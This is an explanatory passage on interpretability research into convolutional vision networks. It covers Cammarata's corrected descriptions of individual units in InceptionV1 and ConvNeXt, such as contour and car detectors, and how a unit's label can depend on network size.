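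Cammarata thinks units are the right place to look, but that their old labels may be wrong. In the corrected descriptions, unit 55 detects a contour rather than cats and cars, and the dog units detect symmetrical things that face the camera. Both descriptions are about shape or pose and apply to many kinds of object. A late unit can therefore detect one coherent feature even if the animal in its picture is incidental.

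The last layer of Cammarata's modern network has units for particular kinds of car, which are better candidates for true object detectors. Even there, a unit's label depends on the size of the network, since the same photograph of a sports car may activate a general car unit in a small network and a sports-car unit in a large one. The new findings apply much less to the original InceptionV1, whose architecture still produced messy deep layers when Cammarata retrained it. A clean last layer in a network like ConvNeXt therefore does not show that units in the 2017 gallery detect only the objects in their pictures.
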